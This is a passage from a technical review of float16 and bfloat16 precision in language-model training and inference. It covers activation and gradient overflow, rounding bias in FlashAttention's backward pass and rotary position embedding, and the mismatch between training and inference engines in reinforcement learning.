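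Such an experiment could also show that both views are partly right, with float16 enlarging outliers that Adam and the architecture create. Float16 might do this by rounding small gradients to zero. Large activations weaken the gradients that pass back through normalization, so more of these gradients could underflow as an outlier grows. Adam can amplify a tiny gradient, but not one that has become zero. If the lost gradients would have reduced the outlier, only weight decay would be left to shrink the weights that produce it. That would fit Ahmadian and colleagues' results, in which the float16 model with weaker weight decay had more outlier features.

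However, underflow could equally make outliers smaller. In McClendon and colleagues' measurements, the gradients that sustained large coordinates were very weak before Adam scaled them up, and float16 might round them to zero too. If float16 does amplify outliers, the gap between formats should be large with Adam and standard layers, and small or absent in a model like He and colleagues' best one, which had almost no outliers.

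## Whether float16 can hold the activations and gradients of current models

A few activations grow very large, and float16 can store values only up to 65,504. Most of the open language models that researchers have measured stay below that limit when they process text, but several of Google's Gemma models go far above it. Gradients may also overflow, even in a model whose activations are small.

### The largest activations in 24 models

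*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 checkpoints from eight model families. The main comparison includes 24 of them, and the other three are instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. Every model processed the same 5,000 samples, about 19.5 million tokens of web text, code, mathematics, reference works and other material. Most samples were 4,096 tokens long.

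While each model ran, the program recorded values in six kinds of places: the embeddings, the residual stream after each update, the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of feed-forward layers, the gates inside feed-forward layers, and the output of the final normalization. A model's peak is the largest absolute value recorded.

A single unusual text could set such a maximum, so Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement on random subsets of 1,000 and 2,000 samples for four models, five times for each size. The peaks stayed at the same order of magnitude, and their standard deviation never exceeded about 10% of the mean.

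Each model's highest value in the main table is exactly representable in bfloat16. For example, 696,320 is 2^19 × (1 + 42/128). This suggests that the models ran in bfloat16, which would let these values exceed float16's limit.

| Model | Largest activation | Compared with 65,504 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 10.6 times |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | at least 245,760 | 3.8 times |
| Gemma-2-27B | at least 157,696 | 2.4 times |
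| gpt-oss-20b | at least 43,008 | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30,848 | 47% |
| Ling-mini, after 20 trillion tokens | 10,240 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | about 1,850 | 3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.2% |

"At least" marks figures from a single representative layer, since other layers may have higher values. This matters most for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Its figure of 43,008 comes from the residual stream, but its activations peak in the output of a feed-forward layer. Float16's maximum is therefore at most 1.5 times that peak, and the peak may reach or exceed it. Three of the four Qwen3.5 models stay below 1,000, and the fourth reaches about 1,850, far below the limit.

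The peak was in the residual stream in 22 of the 24 models. The exceptions were gpt-oss-20b and the smallest Qwen3.5 model, whose peak of 122 was in the output of the final normalization. ANEMLL, an open-source project that adapts language models to the float16 hardware in Apple's devices, found that the separate outputs of Gemma 3's attention and feed-forward layers all fit in float16, but their running sum overflowed.

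### Why size alone does not predict the peak

Peaks usually rise with size within a family. In Qwen2.5 they go from 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters to 13,248 at 7 billion and 30,848 at 32 billion. But Gemma 2's 9B model has a lower peak than its 2B model, while the 27B model reaches nearly 160,000. ANEMLL measured a peak of 104,162 in the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 270 million parameters, but only 61,040 in the 1B model.

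Differences between families are much larger. At 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3's peak is about 380 times Qwen3.5's. Peaks don't consistently rise or fall in newer models either. They rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5, but rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Instruction tuning probably doesn't explain the rise in Gemma, although the Gemma 3 checkpoints are instruction-tuned and the Gemma 2 ones are not. In Qwen2.5, instruction tuning left the peak almost unchanged at two sizes and lowered it at 32B.

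Mixture-of-experts models had lower peaks in both of the matched pairs that Chen and colleagues compared. Qwen3-30B-A3B's peak was 23 times lower than that of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. In the Qwen3.5 pair, the mixture-of-experts model's peak was 14 times lower. Two pairs are not enough to show that the design is responsible, because the training recipes may also have differed. Gpt-oss-20b is also a mixture-of-experts model, but its peak is higher than that of any Qwen model in the survey. DeepSeek-V2 is another exception. To stop it from overflowing in float16, Concurrensee (2025) had to add a special case to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

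Longer training had a smaller effect. Ling-mini's peak rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion, an increase of 34%.

Gemma 3, which has the largest peaks in the survey, is further evidence that training in bfloat16 does not prevent huge activations. In the forum thread *Issue with vLLM Deployment of gemma-3-4b-it on Tesla T4*, a Google employee confirmed that the company trains Gemma in bfloat16. Bfloat16 may even allow such values to persist, because a float16 run whose residual stream reached 696,320 would have failed, forcing its developers to change something. But the survey doesn't test whether float16 makes outlier features worse, because it contains no two models that differ only in training format, and one extreme value may not belong to a coordinate that is large across many tokens.

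### Running a bfloat16 model in float16

A model that works in bfloat16 can fail when loaded in float16. If one coordinate of a token's residual stream reaches 100,000, float16 turns it into infinity. The next normalization then computes an infinite mean square. Dividing by its square root turns the finite coordinates into 0 and the infinite one into NaN. The next matrix product spreads the NaN to every coordinate of that token, and attention can pass it on to later tokens.

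Daniel and Michael (2025), who develop the fine-tuning program Unsloth, found in *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* that both activations and gradients became infinite when they fine-tuned the model in float16 mixed precision. This happened to many users of Gemma 3 on older chips without fast bfloat16, such as Nvidia's T4 and V100.

The failure can be hard to notice. In *Issue with vLLM Deployment of gemma-3-12b-it on Tesla T4*, a user describes a server that ran normally but returned empty answers. Another user's solution was to stop forcing float16. vLLM now does not allow Gemma 3's text model to run in float16, and the error message quoted in *How to run GGUF with vLLM and ROCM* gives "numerical instability" as the reason.

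Reports differ on whether the activations of Gemma 3's 1B model fit in float16. Daniel and Michael's graph shows them exceeding float16's limit, while ANEMLL's figure of 61,040 is 7% below it. LBJ6666 reports in *Regarding the issue of errors in inference when converting to float16* that the 1B text model ran normally in float16, but the larger models, which also accept images, did not. Because the 1B model's activations are so close to the limit, it could overflow on some texts and not others.

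Gemma 4 has similar problems. wenqiangire-commits (2026), who proposed a fix for vLLM, traced one to a subtraction in the image-processing part of two of the larger models. The constants it subtracts are as large as 54,000, so an activation of about 11,500 with the opposite sign causes an overflow. The model then produced a padding token for every image token, and vLLM logged no warning. The smaller E4B model skips this subtraction, but danielhanchen (2026), in *Add Gemma-4 float16 UNSLOTH_FORCE_FLOAT32 patches for GRPO stability*, reports that float16 reinforcement learning on E2B and E4B crashed at the second step, while bfloat16 worked.

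Activations clearly exceeded float16's limit in only three of the 24 models that Chen and colleagues surveyed. This suggests that PyTorch's documentation is too pessimistic about activations when it warns that most models pretrained in bfloat16 cannot operate within float16's range. But Chen and colleagues did not record attention scores, gradients, or activations on texts longer than 4,096 tokens, and any of these could overflow in a model that passes their test.

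### Gradients need their own test

In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) describe preliminary experiments at Nvidia in which float16 training overflowed frequently, even with a loss scale of 1,024, which is far below the values common in pretraining. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, on an agentic software engineering task.

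With a loss scale of S, a gradient g overflows when

|g| × S ≥ 65,520

With S at 1,024, any gradient above about 64 becomes infinite. Both ends of the range move with S:

| Loss scale S | Gradients overflow above | Gradients become zero below |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536, PyTorch's starting value | 1.0 | 4.5 × 10^-13 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 2.9 × 10^-11 |
| 1 | 65,504 | 3.0 × 10^-8 |

The limit applies to every float16 gradient in the backward pass, including the gradients of activations. Clipping the overall gradient doesn't prevent overflow, because the program clips only after the backward pass, when any gradient that overflowed has already become infinite.

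Overflows are more wasteful in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because each skipped update also wastes the answers the model generated for that step. In Nazemi and colleagues' smaller experiments, a single update used 1,024 answers of up to 8,192 tokens each.

They do not say where the overflow started. If it started in the forward pass, no loss scale could have prevented it. The low peaks in the smaller Qwen3.5 models make the backward pass a more likely source, but Chen and colleagues did not measure the 397B model, and agents often work with much longer texts. Small activations could also contribute to large gradients, since normalization passes back larger gradients when the activations are small.

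The result does not rule out float16 for reinforcement learning in general. In their most tightly controlled comparison, Nazemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in float16 without skipping any steps. They also had good results with float16 on models of 14 and 30 billion parameters.

Gradients can also be too large for any useful loss scale. PyTorch's documentation warns that, for models pretrained in bfloat16, the loss scale S may fall below 1 to make the gradients fit. Other software doesn't lower S below 1. Hugging Face's *Debugging* guide shows a log from DeepSpeed, a program for training on many chips, in which S falls from 262,144 to 1 within 27 steps and then stays there. DeepSpeed continues to new batches but still skips the updates.

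### Keeping values within range

The simplest remedy is to keep the residual stream in float32 and use float16 only inside the layers. Each layer normalizes the float32 values, which makes them small enough to fit in float16. Draw Things' *BF16 and Image Generation Models* describes this method for transformers that generate images. It slows those models only a little because additions and normalizations take a small part of the running time. Daniel and Michael's similar fix for Gemma 3 stores activations in bfloat16, does the matrix products in float16 and runs normalization in float32. Storing the activations in float32 would also work but would take twice the memory.

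A float32 residual stream doesn't help if a layer's output overflows before it is added to the stream, which could happen in gpt-oss-20b. In some image models, Draw Things also divides values inside the feed-forward layers by 4 or 8 to prevent overflow. Dividing by a power of two loses no precision unless the result is small enough to be subnormal.

Another remedy is to shrink the whole residual stream by changing the weights. This works because normalization removes any constant factor. Gemma 3 normalizes each layer's output and multiplies it by a learned gain g before adding it to the stream h:

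h ← h + g × norm(f(norm(h)))

Here f is the attention or feed-forward computation. ANEMLL multiplies the embeddings and every such gain by a constant α, so the stream starts out as αh. Since norm(αh) equals norm(h), f receives the same input. The new gain makes f's contribution α times as large, so the stream is still α times its original value after the addition. The final normalization removes α before the output head. The model's output is therefore unchanged, apart from the effects of rounding and a tiny constant inside the normalization.

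Setting α to 3/16 lowers the peak that ANEMLL measured in a 4B version of Gemma 3 from 292,969 to about 54,900. ANEMLL reports a 100% match in quality after rescaling, with no extra work when the model runs. By the same arithmetic, Gemma-3-27B-it would need an α of about 1/16, which would lower its peak to 43,520.

Rescaling has to match the model's structure exactly. Concurrensee's fix for DeepSeek-V2 divides the values by 16 while the model runs. jinzhen-lin (2025) later found that the code assumed only the first layer had an ordinary feed-forward network. DeepSeek-R1 has three such layers, so vLLM shrank its residual stream several times and the model produced meaningless text.

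Clamping, which replaces any value above a chosen maximum with that maximum, is easier to add but changes what the model computes. Hugging Face used it for T5, an older Google model whose larger versions produced NaNs in float16. The forum post *T5 fp16 issue is fixed* explains that infinities appeared after the last matrix of the feed-forward layers and, in some versions, when attention's output was added to the residual stream. The fix checks for infinities at these points and, if it finds any, caps all values at 64,504.

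On a summarization test, the clamped T5-base model scored 18.37 in float16 and 18.39 in float32, and T5-large scored 19.27 and 19.23. Clamping did no visible harm on that test, but it hasn't always worked. In *FP-16 training producing nans on t5-large/flan-t5-xl*, a user still got NaNs after the clamping fix. Another user, in a discussion reposted as Lightrun's *huggingface transformers training with fp16 precision gives nan in longt5*, found that clamping gave much worse results than float32 on a version of T5 for long texts. It also took about an hour to make a set of predictions that took 20 to 30 minutes in float32.

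Clamping a value of 100,000 reduces it by more than a third, and the normalization that follows then makes the other coordinates too large. During training, a clamped value also passes no gradient back. Rescaling avoids both problems. OpenMatch's *T5 Weights Scaling* recommends it for T5 and provides a script that rescales the weights before training.

### Checking a model before switching to float16

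A team can find most of these problems before committing to float16:

1. Check the stored weights and constants. Any above 65,504 will become infinite, and constants close to the limit, like the ones in Gemma 4, leave little room for the activations. ANEMLL's checking tool includes such a test.
2. Run the model in bfloat16 or float32 and record the largest absolute value in every layer, both in the residual stream and in the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers. Include attention scores before the softmax. A thousand samples should give the right order of magnitude, but they should include the longest texts and any images that the model will have to handle.
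3. Compare the peaks with 65,504 and leave a margin. Keeping them below half the limit is a reasonable rule, since peaks vary between samples and can grow in further training. Gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B would fail this test.
4. Run the same inputs in float16 and compare the logits with those from the first run. Looking for crashes is not enough, because several Gemma models failed silently. Hugging Face's overflow detector checks every layer and prints the largest values leading up to the first infinity or NaN.
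5. If the model will be trained, run a few hundred steps on the real task with loss scaling. Record S, the number of skipped steps and the largest gradient in each layer. A scale that keeps falling, or frequent skipped steps after the first few adjustments, means that the gradients do not fit or that the forward pass is overflowing.

The training test should use the same settings as the planned run. The Hugging Face guide includes an example from mT5-small, a multilingual version of T5, in which a feed-forward layer produced a value of 62,700, which still fits in float16. The next step, 10% dropout, divides the values it keeps by 0.9 to compensate for the ones it removes. This raised 62,700 to about 69,700, which overflowed. Dropout is off when a model only generates text, so a test without training would have missed this overflow.

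If only the residual stream overflows, keeping it in float32 or rescaling the weights should be enough. If no useful loss scale fits the gradients into float16's range, bfloat16 is the safer choice on a chip that supports it.

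## What bfloat16's coarser rounding does to attention and position encoding

Bfloat16 avoids most of float16's overflow problems, but the coarser rounding from its seven fraction bits has caused other problems, many of them in attention. Rounding errors in attention usually cancel, but in two well-studied cases they did not, and training runs that had looked normal for thousands of steps went wrong.

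### When rounding errors cancel and when they add up

Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0078 apart. The numbers 1.003, 1.005, 1.010 and 1.014 round to 1, 1.0078, 1.0078 and 1.0156. The largest rounding error is 0.003, but the errors mostly cancel in the sum because two numbers round down and two round up. The rounded numbers add up to 4.03125, which is 0.00075 below the true total of 4.032.

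If all four numbers are 1.003, each rounds down to 1. The total is 4 instead of 4.012, an error 16 times as large.

When rounded numbers are added, the typical error of the total grows with the square root of the number of terms if the individual errors are independent and average zero, but in proportion to the number of terms if they all go in the same direction. For 1,000 numbers spread evenly between their bfloat16 neighbours, the typical error of the total is about 0.07, while for 1,000 copies of 1.003 the error is 3. Training adds up gradients over many tokens and steps, so a small consistent error can do more damage than a larger random one.

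*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) measured where values fell between their bfloat16 neighbours in three Qwen-family models. Intermediate values in the position encoding, the feed-forward activation and the residual sums were spread much less evenly than the outputs of attention and normalization. An uneven spread does not necessarily bias the rounding, but rounding is usually expected to be unbiased because values are assumed to be spread evenly.

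### The FlashAttention failure

FlashAttention is a widely used program that computes attention in blocks, so the chip never has to store the full table of scores between tokens. For more than two years, users of nanoGPT, a small open codebase for training GPT-2, reported that bfloat16 runs with FlashAttention could suddenly diverge. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, by Haiquan Qiu and Quanming Yao, traces one of these failures to its cause.

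They trained a GPT-2 model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer on web text. They used AdamW with no weight decay, a peak learning rate of 0.001 and about half a million tokens per step. The forward pass ran in bfloat16 and the backward pass in float32. The loss exploded after several thousand steps. They recorded the batch order from a failing run and reused it in later tests so that differences in the data could not affect the result.

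Replacing FlashAttention with standard attention in just the second layer helped, as did computing the attention output in float32 for six of that layer's heads. Turning off FlashAttention's block-by-block processing did not help.

The output matters because the backward pass uses it again. For one query, attention turns scores into weights pⱼ and returns o = Σ pⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ are the value vectors. If u is the gradient of that output, the gradient of each score is

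gⱼ = pⱼ(u·vⱼ − δ), with δ = u·o

FlashAttention computes δ from the output o saved in the forward pass, so a rounding error in o changes δ and every score gradient in the row.

The error in o was biased because tokens tied for the top score. Softmax subtracts the largest score before exponentiating, so each tied token gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 before normalization, and its value vector enters the sum unchanged. Suppose two such tokens have values of −2.34375 and −2.359375 in one coordinate. Their sum, −4.703125, is exactly halfway between the bfloat16 neighbours −4.6875 and −4.71875.

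Most values in the affected coordinate were negative, so the other tokens usually add a small negative remainder, which pushes the total past the halfway point between two bfloat16 numbers. In Qiu and Yao's example, the total is −4.70399, which rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. When the two large values add up to an exact bfloat16 number, rounding removes only the small remainder. This error is positive but much smaller, so the errors are negative on average.

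Biased rounding alone would not have been enough. An error e in δ at one token changes the gradient of the query weights by

−αe × (Σ pⱼkⱼ)ᵀx

where α is the attention scale, kⱼ are the keys and x is the layer's input at that token. This is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one vector. If these matrices had differed from token to token, their errors would have largely cancelled. But they were very similar across tokens and training steps, so the errors kept pushing the weights in nearly the same direction.

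The path from rounding to failure went like this:

1. Several tokens tied for the largest score in a row. Attention sinks make this more likely, because many queries give the same token a very high score.
2. Rounding made the attention output too negative in a few coordinates.
3. The gradient u was also negative in those coordinates, so the product of the two made δ too large. Over the 100 steps that Qiu and Yao tracked before the failure, the summed error was consistently positive.
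4. The error in δ multiplied nearly the same matrix at every step, and the query weights drifted.
5. The spectral norm of the weights and the size of the activations grew until the loss exploded.

The repair changes softmax only when the largest score r in a row occurs more than once. The program then subtracts βr instead of r if r is positive, with β between 2 and 8, and subtracts 0 if r is negative. This keeps every weight below 1 before normalization and leaves the normalized probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding. With β = 2, the small GPT-2 model trained stably for 600,000 steps with either AdamW or Muon, and a medium-sized GPT-2 model trained stably for 100,000 steps with AdamW.

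Qiu and Yao found similar ties and matrices in Llama-3.1-8B but did not claim that this model would fail in training. Their detailed evidence comes from one failure in a small model.

### A second error in the backward pass

*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a slower failure in a 450-million-parameter transformer trained on 50 billion tokens with the newer FlashAttention-3. Training looked normal for the first 25 billion tokens. Then the gradient norm grew about a thousandfold and the loss rose, but no NaNs appeared.

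Two of the 24 layers were responsible for the large gradients. When the team recomputed the attention gradients of those two layers in float32 at 33.6 billion tokens, leaving the forward pass unchanged, the median gradient norm of the whole model fell from 5,354 to 18. For one book in one layer, the attention output was off by 0.2%, but the query gradient was about 100 times too large.

Part of the error came from a shortcut in softmax. To save an instruction, FlashAttention-3 scales each score and subtracts the scaled maximum in one step, rounding only once. It has already rounded the scaled maximum, so the largest score does not always become exactly zero. PyTorch's developers had linked this shortcut to NaNs in 2024. FlashAttention-2 got an optional fix, but FlashAttention-3 did not.

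When Chen and colleagues subtracted the maximum before scaling, the gradients stopped exploding. But in attention data from the failed run, the median error in the query gradient was still 219%.

The remaining error comes from rounding the score gradients gⱼ. In exact arithmetic they sum to zero across a row, because the weights sum to 1 and δ is the weighted average of u·vⱼ. The query gradient is α Σ gⱼkⱼ, so adding the same vector to every key leaves it unchanged. After rounding to bfloat16, the gⱼ no longer sum to exactly zero, which adds a multiple of the average key to the query gradient. This error grows as the keys become large compared with the differences between them.

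An example with four keys shows the size of the effect. Each key has 65,536 in its first coordinate, and the score gradients are 1.00293, −1, −0.00293 and 0. These gradients sum to zero, so the first coordinate of the true query gradient is also zero. Bfloat16 rounds 1.00293 to 1, which changes the sum to −0.00293. Multiplying by 65,536 and by an attention scale of 1/8 then gives −24 instead of 0. Float16 could store 1.00293 (exactly 1 + 3/1024) without error, but 65,536 would overflow.

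The team's remedy, GProj, subtracts a small multiple of the attention weights from the rounded score gradients so that they add up to zero again. This reduced the median query-gradient error to 0.34%. The team trained the same model with each version, using the same data and random seed:

| Attention in training | Final loss | Final gradient norm | Typical score in layer 11 at 33.6 billion tokens |
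|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 1.866 | 30.7 | 51,057 |
| FlashAttention-3, average key subtracted first | 1.903 | 233 | 17,272 |
| Softmax repaired | 1.679 | 0.11 | 49,158 |
| Softmax repaired, zero sum restored (GProj) | 1.665 | 0.09 | 7 |
| float32 attention | 1.665 | 0.10 | 7 |

The last column suggests that inaccurate gradients helped make the attention scores so large. The third run looked stable, but its scores were thousands of times larger than those in the last two. GProj slowed each training step by 4.7%, while an optimized float32 version of attention slowed it by 33%.

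Qiu and Yao's repair did not work in this model. The loss stalled near 2.3, and Chen and colleagues stopped the run at 13.2 billion tokens. Subtracting 2r instead of r makes every weight at most exp(−r). When r is 100, that is about 4 × 10^-44, which is below float32's normal range. Near-ties are also common among large scores, because bfloat16 values from 128 to 256 are a whole unit apart, so the repair often applied to rows where it caused underflow.

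It is unclear how common these failures are. The 450M model used no weight decay and did not normalize its queries and keys, a step that can keep attention scores small. In three ordinary transformers with 102 million parameters, the rounding error never exceeded 0.88% of the gradient at the normal learning rate. The runs became unstable at four times that rate. The team checked the largest gradient spike in one of these runs, and float32 gave nearly the same gradient norm, so rounding does not explain that spike.

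Kimi K3 is an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). According to Chen and colleagues, its developers kept the attention output in float32 during training. This addresses errors in the saved output but not the rounding of the score gradients.

### Rotary position embedding at long context

Coarse rounding can also make nearby positions hard to distinguish in attention. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example from an earlier theoretical design that encodes position i as the vector (i, 1, −i, −1), scaled to length 1. A query for position 7 should have its largest dot product with position 7. After rounding to bfloat16, its dot product is 0.998 with position 7 but 1.001 with position 6, so attention retrieves the wrong token. With float16 rounding, the dot product is 1.0005 with position 7 and 0.9997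 with position 6, so position 7 is correctly the better match.

Most language models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, instead. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If Rᵢ is the rotation for position i, then

(Rᵢq)·(Rⱼk) = q·(Rⱼ₋ᵢk)

Position affects the attention score only through the distance j − i, so moving both tokens by the same amount should not change the score. Each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and a constant called the base sets the speeds of the others.

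In exact arithmetic, rotary position embedding makes the attention score for a given query and key depend only on the distance between their positions. Rounding to bfloat16 makes this only approximately true. Take a query and a key that are both (1, 0) in the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions. For adjacent tokens, the exact score is cos 1, or 0.5403. After the rotated vectors are rounded to bfloat16, the score is 0.5391 for positions 0 and 1 but 0.5395 for positions 16 and 17. If both vectors are 32 times longer, these two scores differ by 0.4.

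In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) shifted all the position numbers in 50 texts of 4,096 tokens by amounts from 0 to 2,000. They compared the attention in Meta's LLaMA-2-7B at each shift with the attention at a shift of 16. The attention changed in bfloat16 but not in float32. In the bfloat16 runs, the software computed the rotations in float32 and rounded the results to bfloat16 only for the dot products.

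The first token accounted for most of the change. The difference in its scores grew as the texts lengthened from 64 to 8,192 tokens. A model with random weights showed a much smaller effect, so training amplifies it. Wang and colleagues suspect a link with attention sinks.

They then checked whether this affects what a model can do. Long-context training often packs several documents into one window and blocks attention between them. Position numbers can continue through the window or restart with each document. In exact arithmetic the choice should make no difference, because RoPE depends only on the distance between tokens.

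Their remedy, AnchorAttention, gives all the documents in a window one shared first token, which always has the first position number. Positions then run on through the window, so the model still trains on the full range of rotations. The table shows scores on RULER, a set of long-context tasks such as finding a fact hidden in a long text, after LLaMA-2-7B had trained on 2 billion tokens in windows of 128,000:

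| Attention in training | 128K | 64K | 32K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across all documents | 62.75 | 70.56 | 71.38 | 88.85 |
| Within documents, positions run on | 64.31 | 70.87 | 72.07 | 88.98 |
| Within documents, positions restart | 65.75 | 73.34 | 73.30 | 90.01 |
| AnchorAttention | 66.15 | 77.69 | 74.28 | 90.60 |

Restarting the positions helped by 1.0 to 2.5 points at these lengths. On two other training sets the effect ranged from −0.5 to 1.2 points, small enough that chance could explain much of it. AnchorAttention's larger gains over ordinary attention don't measure the harm from bfloat16, because it also stops the model from attending to unrelated documents. That change also cut training time by more than half. The comparison includes no model trained in float32 or float16, which would have isolated the effect of rounding.

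*Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) derives an upper limit on the RoPE base, equal to one divided by the gap between 1 and the next larger representable number. The limit is 128 in bfloat16 and about 8.4 million in float32. It seems too strict in practice, since Wang and colleagues used a base of 10 million for their 128K models. Ke and colleagues kept the intermediate RoPE calculations in float32, which prevented collapse in their reinforcement learning runs. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Kimi K3 uses no position encoding in its 24 global-attention layers, though its developers may have had reasons unrelated to precision.

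### What removing bits did in 2024

In *To FP8 and Back Again*, Lee, Bae and colleagues (2024) studied how sensitive training was to the number of bits. They trained GPT-2 in nanoGPT with many random seeds, for 5% of the usual number of steps. In bfloat16, 18 of 188 runs diverged, while none of 70 did in TF32, an Nvidia format with bfloat16's exponent bits and float16's ten fraction bits. If TF32 runs diverged at the rate observed in bfloat16, the probability of seeing no divergences in 70 runs would be about one in 1,100.

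This is the best evidence that bfloat16's short fraction can make pretraining less reliable. Running the first two layers in TF32 was enough to prevent the divergence they saw. Qiu and Yao later located their failure in the second layer of a model of the same size from the same codebase, so both teams may have seen the same problem.

Lee and colleagues then removed bits from bfloat16 in small Llama models by emulating shorter formats in the matrix products outside attention. With one fewer exponent bit, the model learned nothing. The cause was the lower maximum value, since cutting off only the smallest values did no harm. But seven exponent bits still allow values up to about 10^19, and large models have been trained in float16, which has five, so the result probably reflects something specific to the emulation or the output head. When they left the head at full precision, the model trained,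 but unstably.

Removing fraction bits had a more gradual effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the team measured how much the loss could rise when they slightly changed the last token's logits, and called this sharpness. After 5,000 steps it looked like this:

| Fraction bits | Sharpness | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.927 | diverged |
| 4 | 1.439 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.628 | no divergence yet |
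| 6 | 0.248 | no divergence |
| 7 (bfloat16) | 0.215 | no divergence |

They also trained a 120-million-parameter model with 18 seeds at each of two learning rates. With five fraction bits the loss spiked more often than in bfloat16, especially at the higher rate, but no run diverged. Lee and colleagues concluded that the 8-bit methods of the time were not robust enough to save money. That conclusion is out of date, since developers have trained much larger models in 8 and even 4 bits. Judging by the sharpness values, most of the benefit still seems to come before the seventh fraction bit, but the team did not test more than seven in this experiment.

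### Whether float16 would pretrain a better model

These studies compared bfloat16 with float32, TF32 or shorter formats, and none of them trained a model in float16. They fixed the problems by changing a small part of the computation. A team that runs into one of these problems can keep an attention output in float32 or install a corrected program, without giving up bfloat16's range elsewhere.

Float16 would make many of the rounding errors about eight times smaller. It would not restore the zero sum in attention's backward pass, where many score gradients are so small that some could underflow. It would also bring back loss scaling and the risk of overflow in the residual stream.

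No one seems to have published a direct comparison of pretraining loss in the two formats for a large language model. The closest evidence is from Ahmadian and colleagues, whose float16 models were slightly less accurate than their bfloat16 counterparts even before quantization. This doesn't support the idea that float16's extra precision improves pretraining.

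## The case for precision: float16 in reinforcement learning

The strongest case for float16 comes from reinforcement learning, where the generation and training engines give different probabilities to the same text. Qi and colleagues found that in bfloat16 this training-inference mismatch can grow until training collapses, and that float16 nearly removes it. Other teams have since confirmed that float16 reduces the mismatch, but several have also trained stably in bfloat16, and one saw a float16 run collapse.

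### How two engines come to disagree

In a typical setup, a generation engine such as vLLM produces several answers to each question. A checker gives each answer a reward, often 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training engine then computes the probability of every token in those answers and changes the weights so that rewarded answers become more likely. The new weights go back to the generation engine and the cycle repeats.

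The generation and training engines would compute the same probabilities in exact arithmetic. But *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they use different low-level programs, add numbers in different orders and may round at different points. The generation engine produces one token at a time, while the training engine processes a whole answer at once, so they split the same sums differently.

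Suppose the two engines add the same numbers in different orders and get 1.003905 and 1.003907 in float32. The midpoint between the bfloat16 neighbours 1 and 1.0078 is 1.00390625, so one engine stores 1 and the other stores 1.0078. Rounding has made the difference almost 4,000 times larger. In float16, both results round to 1 + 4/1024, and the difference disappears. The same thing can happen at float16's own midpoints, but the jump is only an eighth as large.

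Later layers pass these differences on to the output. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, traced one sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote in bfloat16. The two engines gave nearly the same probabilities at most tokens. But after "The problem states", the most likely continuation was "that" in the generation engine, whereas in the training engine it was a colon and a line break, with a probability of 56%. In a smaller model, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest in a batch could reach about 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability.

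Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding differences because their routers either select an expert or don't. A small difference in router scores can make the two engines send the same token to different experts, and their computations at that layer then have little in common.

The gap also grows with the length of the answer, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Ke and colleagues measured this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The difference averaged 0.00065 per token, but the answers averaged about 5,600 tokens, so it added up to 3.65 per answer. The training engine therefore gave a typical answer about 1/38 of the probability that the generation engine gave it. For Qwen3-8B-Base, whose answers were about 1,070 tokens long, the difference was 0.40 per answer, which makes a typical answer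 about a third less likely under the training engine.

### The biased gradient and how to correct it

Let π(y) be the training engine's probability for an answer y, μ(y) the generation engine's, and R(y) the reward. To raise the average reward, training should follow the gradient

∇J = E over y drawn from π of [R(y) ∇log π(y)]

where E means the average. But the answers come from the generation engine, so the program actually computes

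∇J_biased = E over y drawn from μ of [R(y) ∇log π(y)]

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and π gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 while μ gives it 0.6. If z is the training engine's log-odds for the right answer, the gradient of log π(right) with respect to z is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The true gradient is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the program computes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 on average, which is 20% too high.

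Importance sampling removes this bias by weighting each answer by

w(y) = π(y) / μ(y)

In the example, the right answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, which brings the gradient back to 0.25. The weighted gradient is correct on average but very noisy for long answers. A typical answer in the 1.5B model would get a weight of about 1/38 and hardly count, while a few answers with very large weights could dominate the batch.

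Two common variants accept some bias in return for less noise. Truncated importance sampling replaces w with min(w, C), where C is a chosen limit. Masked importance sampling keeps w if it is at most C and otherwise drops the answer. A program can also compute a separate weight for each token. These weights stay much closer to 1, but each corrects only the choice of the next token, not the difference between the two engines' chances of producing the text before it.

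Most training programs already contain a probability ratio for another purpose. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question and often takes several optimizer steps on one batch. It clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 or 1.28, so that no batch changes the model too much. The full ratio has two factors:

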